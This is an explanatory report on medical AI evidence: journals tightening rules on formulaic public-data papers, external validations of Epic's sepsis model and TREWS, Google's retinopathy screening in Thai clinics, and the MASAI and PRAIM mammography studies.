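Publishers responded by making such papers harder to publish. In mid-2024, Frontiers began requiring independent validation for Mendelian randomisation studies, which use genetic variants to test whether something such as high cholesterol causes a disease. Public genetic data had made these studies easy to mass-produce too. According to Frontiers' own account, *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), submissions fell by 61% in the first month and by more than 70% in the longer run.

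NHANES submissions kept growing, so in May 2025 Frontiers extended the requirement to all papers based on simple queries of public data. Authors must now add a new experiment or further data from their own institution, which makes one of the slow stages of research compulsory again. By September 2025 Frontiers had rejected 1,382 NHANES papers under the new rule, and 5,513 Mendelian randomisation studies since July 2024. A later Taiwanese news report, 康 (2026), *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*, cites MedPage Today figures showing that Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 simple public-data papers in a single year, including over 3,000 based on NHANES. Frontiers had published 22% of the papers in Suchak and colleagues' sample, more than any other publishing group they listed.

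PLOS, a non-profit publisher, tightened its standards for papers based on public health databases in 2025. Its editors now check whether a paper has a legitimate research question and how old the data are. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that the editor-in-chief of PLOS's largest journal said the rejection rate for such papers had risen from 40% to 94%. The *Journal of Global Health* instead issued a reporting checklist for papers that use open data. Rumi Chunara, a New York University researcher who sometimes uses public data, says in NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* that such checklists take a lot of time but "make for good-quality work".

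### Whether papers improved or moved elsewhere

A high rejection rate shows that a journal is stricter, but not that the literature as a whole has improved, because authors can send rejected papers to other journals. Maupin and colleagues suspect that the new rules may have diverted weak papers to other journals more than they reduced their number. Checking this would require tracing the rejected manuscripts. Frontiers and PLOS have published figures or statements on rejections, but these do not cover what happened to the papers afterwards.

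The total number of papers gives some indirect evidence. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) used trends from 2014 to 2022 to forecast the number of papers for each of 36 health data sources. They flagged nine sources whose 2025 totals were well above the forecast. Those sources accounted for 23,005 papers that year, about 11,600 more than expected. The table shows six of the nine.

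| Data source | Who can use it | Papers in 2025, compared with 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER, US public health statistics | Anyone | 17.4 times |
| TriNetX, patient records | Institutions with a licence | 8.0 times |
| FAERS, reports of drug side effects | Anyone | 5.6 times |
| NHANES | Anyone | 2.4 times |
| UK Biobank, a study of British volunteers | Approved applicants, though some genetic results are open | 2.3 times |
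| MIMIC, hospital records | Researchers with credentials | 2.3 times |

The much faster growth of CDC WONDER papers is consistent with authors leaving NHANES for other datasets, but they might have discovered WONDER anyway. Many papers published in 2025 were written before the rules, so the rules could not yet have had their full effect. The figures also don't measure the quality of the papers. Spick and colleagues call the excess low-value, but some of it may be sound work that AI helped researchers finish sooner. Titles did become more uniform, which suggests that many authors use templates. The word "trends" appeared in 20% of WONDER titles in 2022 and 69% in 2025.

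The growth in MIMIC papers is the most relevant to prediction models, because many teams train them on MIMIC records. The share of MIMIC papers with "mortality" in the title rose from 18% to 31%. This could reflect a rise in models that predict death, but papers that report only a simple association with mortality can also use the word in their titles.

Papers based on TriNetX and MIMIC also multiplied, although both restrict who can use them, so free access is not the only cause of the growth. Restrictions also do not always work as intended. UK Biobank requires applicants to state their research question and to quote an application number in their papers. *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices* reports that, of 321 audited Biobank papers on topics common in formulaic research, 7% had no valid application number and 25% had strayed substantially from the stated question.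 UK Biobank may have approved some of these changes, but it does not publish such approvals.

### The case for open data

Stricter rules may also now prevent a researcher with a good question but no laboratory or hospital data from publishing a sound NHANES analysis in some journals. Ide and Nakayama say a 94% rejection rate seems high and warn that it could exclude exploratory work. They add that editors can easily mistake inexperience for bad faith. Suchak and colleagues say that many of the associations they reviewed remain interesting even after correction.

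NCHS has no plans to restrict access to NHANES. A 2018 law requires US agencies to make their data public by default, and the country relies on the survey for information about what Americans eat. NCHS leaves responsibility for the quality of each analysis to its authors and the journal. Suchak and colleagues would prefer that data providers register users and require an account number in every paper, and that journals appoint specialist statistical reviewers.

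The incentive to publish weak papers is much older than the AI tools. In Craig's interview *John Ioannidis*, the Stanford professor blames unreliable medical research on conflicts of interest, poor statistics and small, fragmented studies, and says AI-generated fraud adds to the problem. 康 reports that Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, wants medical schools and universities to stop encouraging researchers to publish so much.

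Before chatbots existed, genetics had a similar flood of false findings when researchers became able to test huge numbers of genetic variants. The field responded with much stricter significance thresholds, reporting standards and studies registered in advance. Spick and colleagues used genomics as a comparison for their nine datasets, and the number of genomics papers grew only 1.4-fold between 2022 and 2025. But they doubt that open data will help as much as it did in genetics, now that AI can search a dataset for publishable results.

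## Sepsis alerts in US hospitals and retinal screening in Thailand

Epic, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, offers a model that warns staff of sepsis. Google developed one to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to blood vessels at the back of the eye. Both companies had plenty of patient data and didn't need a string of quick papers to get their models into use, so easy publication cannot be the main cause of the problems these two models had.

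### How Epic's sepsis model reached hospitals

About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as a fever and a fast heartbeat, occur in many other illnesses. Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, uses vital signs, laboratory results and other information from each patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. According to Karandeep Singh, who studied the model at the University of Michigan, the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Each hospital sets the score at which staff get an alert.

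Epic's sepsis model used logistic regression with a penalty that limits overfitting, a method any university team could have used. Epic's advantages were its data and its customers. It developed and validated the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The median COVID-19 prognostic model had about a thousandth as many patients.

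Hospitals that already kept their records with Epic could get its sepsis model inside software their staff used every day. Epic also gave hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms, according to a 2021 investigation by the news site STAT, summarised in *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by June 2021, when researchers at Michigan published a large independent test.

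### What the Michigan researchers found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%).

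Doctors had already noticed most of the 843 patients. Only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, and an early warning is meant to help these patients. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183. The workload could have been greater, since a score that updates every 15 minutes can trigger repeated alerts about the same patient.

This was one academic hospital, but tests elsewhere gave similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an AUC of 0.65. Performance varied widely between hospitals. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.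 These hospitals probably most need a good warning system.

### Learning from doctors' suspicions

Singh attributes the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to the labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. A patient with sepsis whom the hospital billed only for pneumonia would be labeled as not having sepsis, so the model learned partly to predict billing. Epic had also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. As Singh points out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, and a model trained on these labels can't learn from the cases they missed.

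The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 pm and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. At 2.15 the model raises the patient's score because of these orders. If laboratory results confirm sepsis at 5 pm, an evaluation will count this as a warning almost three hours early, although the doctor had suspected sepsis first. This is a form of leakage, because the model is using the doctor's judgement, as recorded in the orders.

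The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults in hospital, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, when they counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

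Part of this fall would occur with any model, because patients show fewer signs of illness early on. But a hospital still needs accurate early predictions. None of these problems would have shown up as a shortage of data, and another million records with the same labels would have taught the model the same thing.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the 2021 study used a low threshold, suited to a team that checks many patients, and that a higher one would give ward doctors fewer false alarms. It also said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the 183 patients "otherwise might have been missed" (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). According to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), Epic also cited a preprint from Colorado in which the model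 was more accurate than the hospital system's existing warning score.

The argument about the threshold does not apply to the AUC, which is the same at every threshold. Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more cases than the 67% it already missed. The Colorado comparison is a fairer point, since a mediocre model can still improve on what a hospital has. Epic was also right that local tuning matters, but the original model had fixed weights, so changing the alert threshold did not improve how it ranked patients.

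Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. The company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on signs of infection and organ damage, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The new version uses many small decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. In the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in the University of Texas case study *A.I. Transparency* from Ethics Unwrapped, Epic had retreated from its claim that a "plug-and-play model could save lives".

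### The revised model at new hospitals

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the health systems, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case caught within 12 hours |
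|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The original model had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so the revision was an improvement. The revised model was also better at predicting sepsis before doctors suspected it, with an AUC still between 0.80 and 0.90 when only predictions made before the first sign of clinical suspicion were counted. The revision introduced better labels, local data and a newer method together, so the study cannot show which of them helped most. Still, the gain is good evidence for the data explanation, at least for the version that blames poor labels and mismatched patients rather than a shortage of data.

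Hospitals cannot simply copy each other's alert thresholds. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory, even with both thresholds set to catch the same share of cases. The model also cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and before a count was available, so the researchers had to exclude these patients, who would benefit more from faster lab results than from a better algorithm.

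The high AUCs partly reflect which patients the studies included. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model during 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts hospital group without showing its scores to staff. The AUC was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are fairly easy to identify as low risk.

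Measured performance also depended on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same encounters and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of them, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Experts have not agreed on one definition, so even perfect records would not give a model an undisputed label to learn.

Another difficulty is that these AUCs describe whole stays, while a nurse sees a score at a particular moment. An evaluation that uses only the highest score of a patient's stay can ignore hundreds of others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study, reports that the revised model had an AUC of 0.86 when each patient was counted once, but 0.62 when every prediction was counted separately.

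### Too many alerts, and patients who changed

Even the revised model gives staff 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis it catches within the next 12 hours. People who receive so many false alarms start to ignore them, which hospitals call alert fatigue. In a podcast interview quoted by MedCity News, Anand Habib, a San Francisco physician, described a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. The original model flagged him for possible sepsis two or three times a day, and each alert left the nurses wondering whether they were failing him. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, cites a large health system whose staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

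Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The number of alerts can also jump when the mix of patients changes. Piatek describes a study of 24 hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified. But Epic had trained the model on patients from before the pandemic, and COVID-19 causes many of the same signs as sepsis. Nurses at Michigan found the volume unmanageable, and the hospital paused the alerts.

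A model can also change medical practice, which makes it harder to evaluate. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert then looks correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They think the effect was small because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version replaced the old one, but that comparison would not reveal a distortion the old version had already introduced.

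### TREWS, a sepsis system that doctors answered

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built a different sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians' experience with it, explains that the team trained TREWS on five years of records from three hospitals. At the clinicians' suggestion, the version in use waited for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert. It also checked for other illnesses that resemble sepsis, such as long-standing conditions that affect the same blood tests.

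TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, about one for every 15. Staff assessed 89% of the alerts and judged 38% of those to be sepsis. The model caught 82% of sepsis cases. Its results are not directly comparable with those of Epic's original model at Michigan, because clinicians who had seen the alert decided whether a TREWS patient had sepsis, while the Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria to the records. Epic's figures were much worse: the model flagged almost one stay in five, and about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Waiting for organ damage also makes an alert more accurate but later.

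The main evidence that TREWS helped patients is a prospective study by Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) in *Nature Medicine*. They followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between patients.

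Mirugwe calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned patients at random to a prompt or a late response. Doctors may confirm an alert sooner on a quiet ward, where patients get better care anyway, or when the illness is easy to recognise and treat. The adjustment can account only for differences in the records. Prompt responses to the alerts probably helped patients, but the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the study does not show how the same hospitals would have done without TREWS.

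Mirugwe attributes much of TREWS's success to nurses and doctors being involved in its design, but notes that the two systems also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support that hospitals gave them. A randomised study of Epic's original model supports the idea that the response to an alert matters. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) assigned 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth either to usual care or to care in which the doctor and a pharmacist received the model's alerts. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours with usual care, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. The model that did so badly at Michigan was apparently useful in an emergency department where a pharmacist was ready to act on its alerts. The study was small and took place at one hospital, so the benefit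 may not carry over to others.

### Google's retinopathy model before it reached a clinic

Diabetic retinopathy can cause blindness, but early detection and treatment usually prevent it. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country has about 4.5 million of them and only around 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take weeks. A model that read the photographs on the spot could shorten the wait.

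Google had a strong candidate for retinal screening. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2016 that they had trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs, each labelled by three to seven eye doctors from a panel of 54. The network had an AUC of 0.99 on two separate test sets. With its threshold set for high sensitivity, it detected 97.5% of referable disease in one set and 96.1% in the other, and it correctly cleared more than 93% of the patients without it.

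These are much better data than most of the Alzheimer's or COVID-19 teams had, and several doctors had checked every label. Researchers then tested the model on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's screening programme, and it again did very well. So Google had done the external validation that most published models lack, and had done it in the country where the model would be used. But the test included only photographs clear enough to grade, so it could not show what would happen when a nurse took a poor one.

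### What happened in the Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed Google's retinal screening system and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020). Google had designed the system to reject photographs below a certain quality, because it could miss disease in a blurred image. In the clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, and most clinics had no room they could darken to widen patients' pupils and let the camera capture more of the retina.

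A rejected photograph meant a referral to a specialist, often at another hospital on another day. Some patients would have to take time off work or find transport for an appointment that the nurse believed they did not need. Nurses also spent time retaking photographs or trying to edit them until the system accepted them. If the system rejected 21% of images independently and each patient had one photograph per eye, 38% of patients would have at least one rejected image. The true share was probably lower, because a patient with one poor photograph is more likely to have a second, but it could still have been well above 21%.

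The images also had to be uploaded to Google's servers. The model needed only a few seconds to read an image, but where the internet connection was slow, using it made the clinic slower because each upload held up the queue. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 am and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

None of this shows that the model misread the photographs it accepted. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later prospective study of 7,651 patients in the Thai national screening programme, found that the model was right about vision-threatening disease in 94.7% of cases. The model caught 91% of the patients who had it, while the regional specialists who checked every image caught 85%.

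The study does not show that Google had solved the problems in the clinics. It enrolled patients between December 2018 and March 2020, before Beede and colleagues published their findings. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, something Thailand could not do for everyone with only 200 of them. Staff referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. The study did not compare patients' eyesight with that of similar people screened the old way.

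In October 2024 Google announced that it had licensed the system to companies in India and Thailand, which aimed to provide six million free screenings over ten years. In India, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of about 1% of the patients the system had screened through a large eye hospital's network between 2019 and 2023. Among those with gradable photographs, the system detected 97% of the most severe cases. This is strong evidence of accuracy in routine use, though it comes from a network run by eye specialists. For Thailand the public figure is a target for the coming decade, so we can't tell from it how many clinics were using the system in 2025 or 2026.

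### Which faults came from the data

Running Google's model on a computer in the clinic would have removed the delay caused by slow uploads in Thailand, whereas training it on more photographs would not have helped. The extra journeys came mostly from the rule about what to do with a rejected image. If a nurse could have sent the image to a specialist online, as before, the patient could have stayed at home.

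The system rejected photographs for two reasons. First, the clinics' photographs were worse than those the developers had used, so the training data did not match practice. More training images taken by hurried nurses in dim rooms might have let Google relax the quality threshold safely. Second, some photographs did not show enough of the retina for anyone to judge, and fixing those requires a darker room or eye drops that widen the pupils. Mirugwe describes a similar problem in northern India with a retinopathy algorithm whose developer the article does not name. The algorithm detected 87% of cases in validation but only 60% to 80% in public clinics, where at worst it correctly cleared only 14% of healthy patients. Mirugwe blames this partly on cameras that photograph the eye without drops.

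The first problems with Epic's model were in its data. Billing codes were poor labels, and treatment orders gave the model information that doctors already had. The revised version ranks patients much better, as one would expect if the labels and the lack of local training had limited its performance. Alert fatigue has persisted despite this improvement. Because sepsis is uncommon, even a fairly accurate model will produce mostly false alarms, and someone has to decide who answers them, how quickly, and what other work they set aside to do so.

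The Thai case supports the deployment explanation most clearly. A model that was accurate on local photographs ran into difficulty there because of lighting, internet connections and referral rules. The explanation fits the sepsis case less well. Hospitals had no accurate early warning from Epic in 2018, so nobody can say how well they would have used one.

### A low barrier to adoption

Someone who favours the low-barrier explanation could reply that Epic's model also spread for lack of a barrier, since nobody had to show that it worked before hundreds of hospitals turned it on. The check was missing at adoption rather than publication, and the incentives were those of a software company and its customers. But as in research, building and distributing the model took much less effort than finding out whether it helped patients.

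MedCity News reports that US regulators had not reviewed many of the models hospitals use, and that the usual route to market requires only that a device be "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. It surveyed hospitals in 2021 and found several using algorithms to predict COVID-19 or its course, none of which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. That left testing to the hospitals. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them on their own patients, and a small hospital may have no statistician to do it.

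This also helps to explain why hospitals would widely adopt a weak model, which none of the three explanations predicts. Many hospitals seem to have taken the model that came with their record-keeping software. A university with a better model would have had to persuade them to connect a second system, even if few weak papers had been published.

Stricter journals would not have prevented this, because Epic did not need a journal to distribute its model. The problem came to light when independent researchers tested the model and a medical journal published the result. By then three years had passed, partly because the model was proprietary and only Epic's customers could examine it. Singh recommended more oversight of clinical software and more open models that anyone can test and that hospitals can switch off if they prove useless.

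Regulation of sepsis tools has since tightened a little. The FDA first cleared an AI sepsis tool in 2024, according to Ethics Unwrapped. Bayesian Health, which grew out of the TREWS research, applied for clearance in March 2025 and received it on 30 April 2026 (FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026)). The company claims its device is the first cleared AI system to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it (CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*). 510(k) clearance rests on equivalence to an earlier device, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

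Hospitals have been slow to drop the original Epic model. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, were using the revised version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. By then the Michigan results had been public for four years and the replacement had been available for almost three. Training the new version on local patients takes data, staff and time, and a hospital that never measured how the old one performed has little reason to switch.

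## Breast cancer screening with AI in a randomised trial

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before independent researchers published a large test of it. Swedish researchers ran a more rigorous test of AI that reads mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI, then counted the cancers each kind of screening had missed. The published research on such systems was poor when they enrolled the first women in April 2021.

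### What the research looked like in 2021

Breast screening looks for cancer in women without symptoms. In many countries two radiologists read each mammogram separately, which takes a lot of scarce specialists' time, and programmes still miss between 15% and 35% of cancers. The UK National Screening Committee commissioned a review of whether AI was ready to help. In *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) found 4,016 records and kept 12 studies, excluding, among others, those with no validation at a different centre. None of the 12 had tested AI prospectively in a working screening programme.

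Five small studies of 1,086 women in total all found AI more accurate than a single radiologist. But almost half of these women had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening, and the radiologists read the images in a laboratory. Three larger studies compared 36 AI systems with the decisions radiologists had made about 79,910 women in practice. Thirty-four of the systems were less accurate than one radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two radiologists working together.

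Most of the 36 systems were entries in one contest. At a threshold that caught the same share of cancers as the first radiologist, the winning system wrongly flagged about 120 of every 1,000 healthy women, compared with 33 for the radiologist. As with the Alzheimer's models, the small studies reported more favourable results.

The larger studies were biased against AI in one way. If a system flagged a mammogram that the radiologists had cleared, nobody had done a biopsy, so the study counted the flag as a false alarm unless a tumour appeared during follow-up. Some of those women may have had cancers that took longer to show. To find out, researchers needed to call back the women whom AI flagged and examine them, which they could not do in a study of stored images.

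### The dispute over Google's study

Google's system, which McKinney and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020, was one of the two that beat a single radiologist. It detected 56% of cancers in a US dataset, compared with 48% for the original radiologists, and raised fewer false alarms. Freeman and colleagues noted that these radiologists had done worse than radiologists usually do in practice.

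In *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) objected that nobody could check the work, and called Google's paper "a promotion of a closed technology". They pointed out that Google had withheld its code and left out settings needed to repeat the training. For two of the system's three networks, for example, it had not given the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step.

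Google's researchers published the missing settings and replied that much of the code was already public and that most of the rest ran the company's own computers. Other scientists could apply for access to the larger of the two datasets, which was British, but Google did not own the American one. The researchers also declined to release the trained model, because regulators would probably treat it as a medical device and it might reveal information about the patients in its training data.

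Google answered the complaint about settings better than the one about the model. A hospital can judge a model without retraining it, but outsiders need access to the model to test it. Companies can allow such tests without publishing anything. Swedish researchers had already compared three commercial systems on the same mammograms, but they did not name the systems. Freeman and colleagues said this made the results useless to anyone choosing a product. The Swedish trial also used a commercial product, and its results do not depend on whether anyone can see the code.

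### How the Swedish trial worked

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme, half to standard reading by two radiologists and half to reading with AI. Because the assignment was random, any large difference in results should come from the AI and how radiologists used it.

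The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Having a radiologist read every mammogram was a sensible precaution, because in an earlier Swedish study that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, a version of Transpara rated 53% of women as low risk, including 10% of the women whose cancers radiologists had found.

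The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Some were missed on the mammogram and others grew afterwards. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Counting them helps show whether AI misses dangerous cancers, which counting only the cancers it finds would not show, since many of those could be harmless.

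MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new method was not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. This was a useful question because radiologists are scarce, so an equally safe method that took less of their time would be an improvement.

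### What MASAI found

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) presents the results of the trial's three reports. The recall and false-positive figures below come from the first 80,033 women, and the other figures come from the whole trial. A recall means calling a woman back for more tests, and a false positive is a recall that finds no cancer.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
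| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, this drop implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms in the AI group were read by only one radiologist.

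There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, or 12% fewer with AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as a reduction, but the difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI therefore stayed within the 20% limit, though not by much. Fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

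### What the trial cannot show

MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and Sánchez notes that it did not measure overdiagnosis either. Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms. It can lead to unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy. Published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from 1% to 54% of the cancers found.

The results are compatible with some overdiagnosis. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within the two years. Many would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case the women gained an earlier diagnosis, but some might never have caused harm. The rise in sensitivity doesn't show how many were harmless, because finding a harmless cancer raises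 sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing the number of cancers in each group at later screenings would give a better estimate of overdiagnosis.

The trial also tested only one product in one country, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI could not save work there by removing the second reading. The trial was also too short to show whether radiologists who rely on AI for years become worse at reading mammograms without it. Sánchez describes one colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI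 came into routine use and 22.4% afterward. The study had no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

### The larger but weaker German study

PRAIM, a study in Germany's screening programme, covered more than four times as many women as MASAI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal". If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning and prompted the radiologist to look again.

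Each woman's group depended on which software her radiologists chose for her mammogram. She counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI program instead of their usual one. Radiologists could see the "normal" labels in the list of waiting cases before choosing. Some used the AI program for the cases labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI program at first lacked a convenient zoom. This left the AI group with more of the easy cases. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias" and had to change their planned analysis.

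They corrected for it by estimating how likely each pair of radiologists was to use the AI program for each type of case, and giving most weight to cases where the choice could have gone either way. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI, uncorrected | Without AI, uncorrected | With AI, corrected | Without AI, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
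| Women recalled | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before the correction, AI seemed to increase recalls, and afterwards it seemed to reduce them slightly. The researchers chose their method by simulation, and several other methods gave similar results. But a correction can only account for causes the researchers have identified, whereas random assignment also balances unknown ones. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

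After the AI's warnings, radiologists in PRAIM changed their minds and found 204 cancers, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, a figure that does not depend on the correction. The second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway, but the number is close to the corrected gain of 1.0 per 1,000. More than half of that gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, which often carries a greater risk of overdiagnosis. PRAIM had no results on interval cancers when it was published.

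PRAIM shows that AI can work across 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. PRAIM and MASAI together are stronger evidence for AI in screening than either is alone, though most of the evidence that AI caused the improvement comes from MASAI.

### Why mammography could support a trial

Screening programmes produce the kind of data that most medical AI lacks. They invite healthy women at regular intervals, take the same standard images each time and later learn who had cancer. A biopsy is also a far better label than the billing codes used for the first Epic sepsis model. Vara trained its system on more than two million images, used later screenings to confirm the normal ones, and had radiologists outline findings on over 200,000. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), Lång, Hofvind and colleagues could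 look up the earlier mammograms of 429 consecutive women in southern Sweden who had developed an interval cancer.

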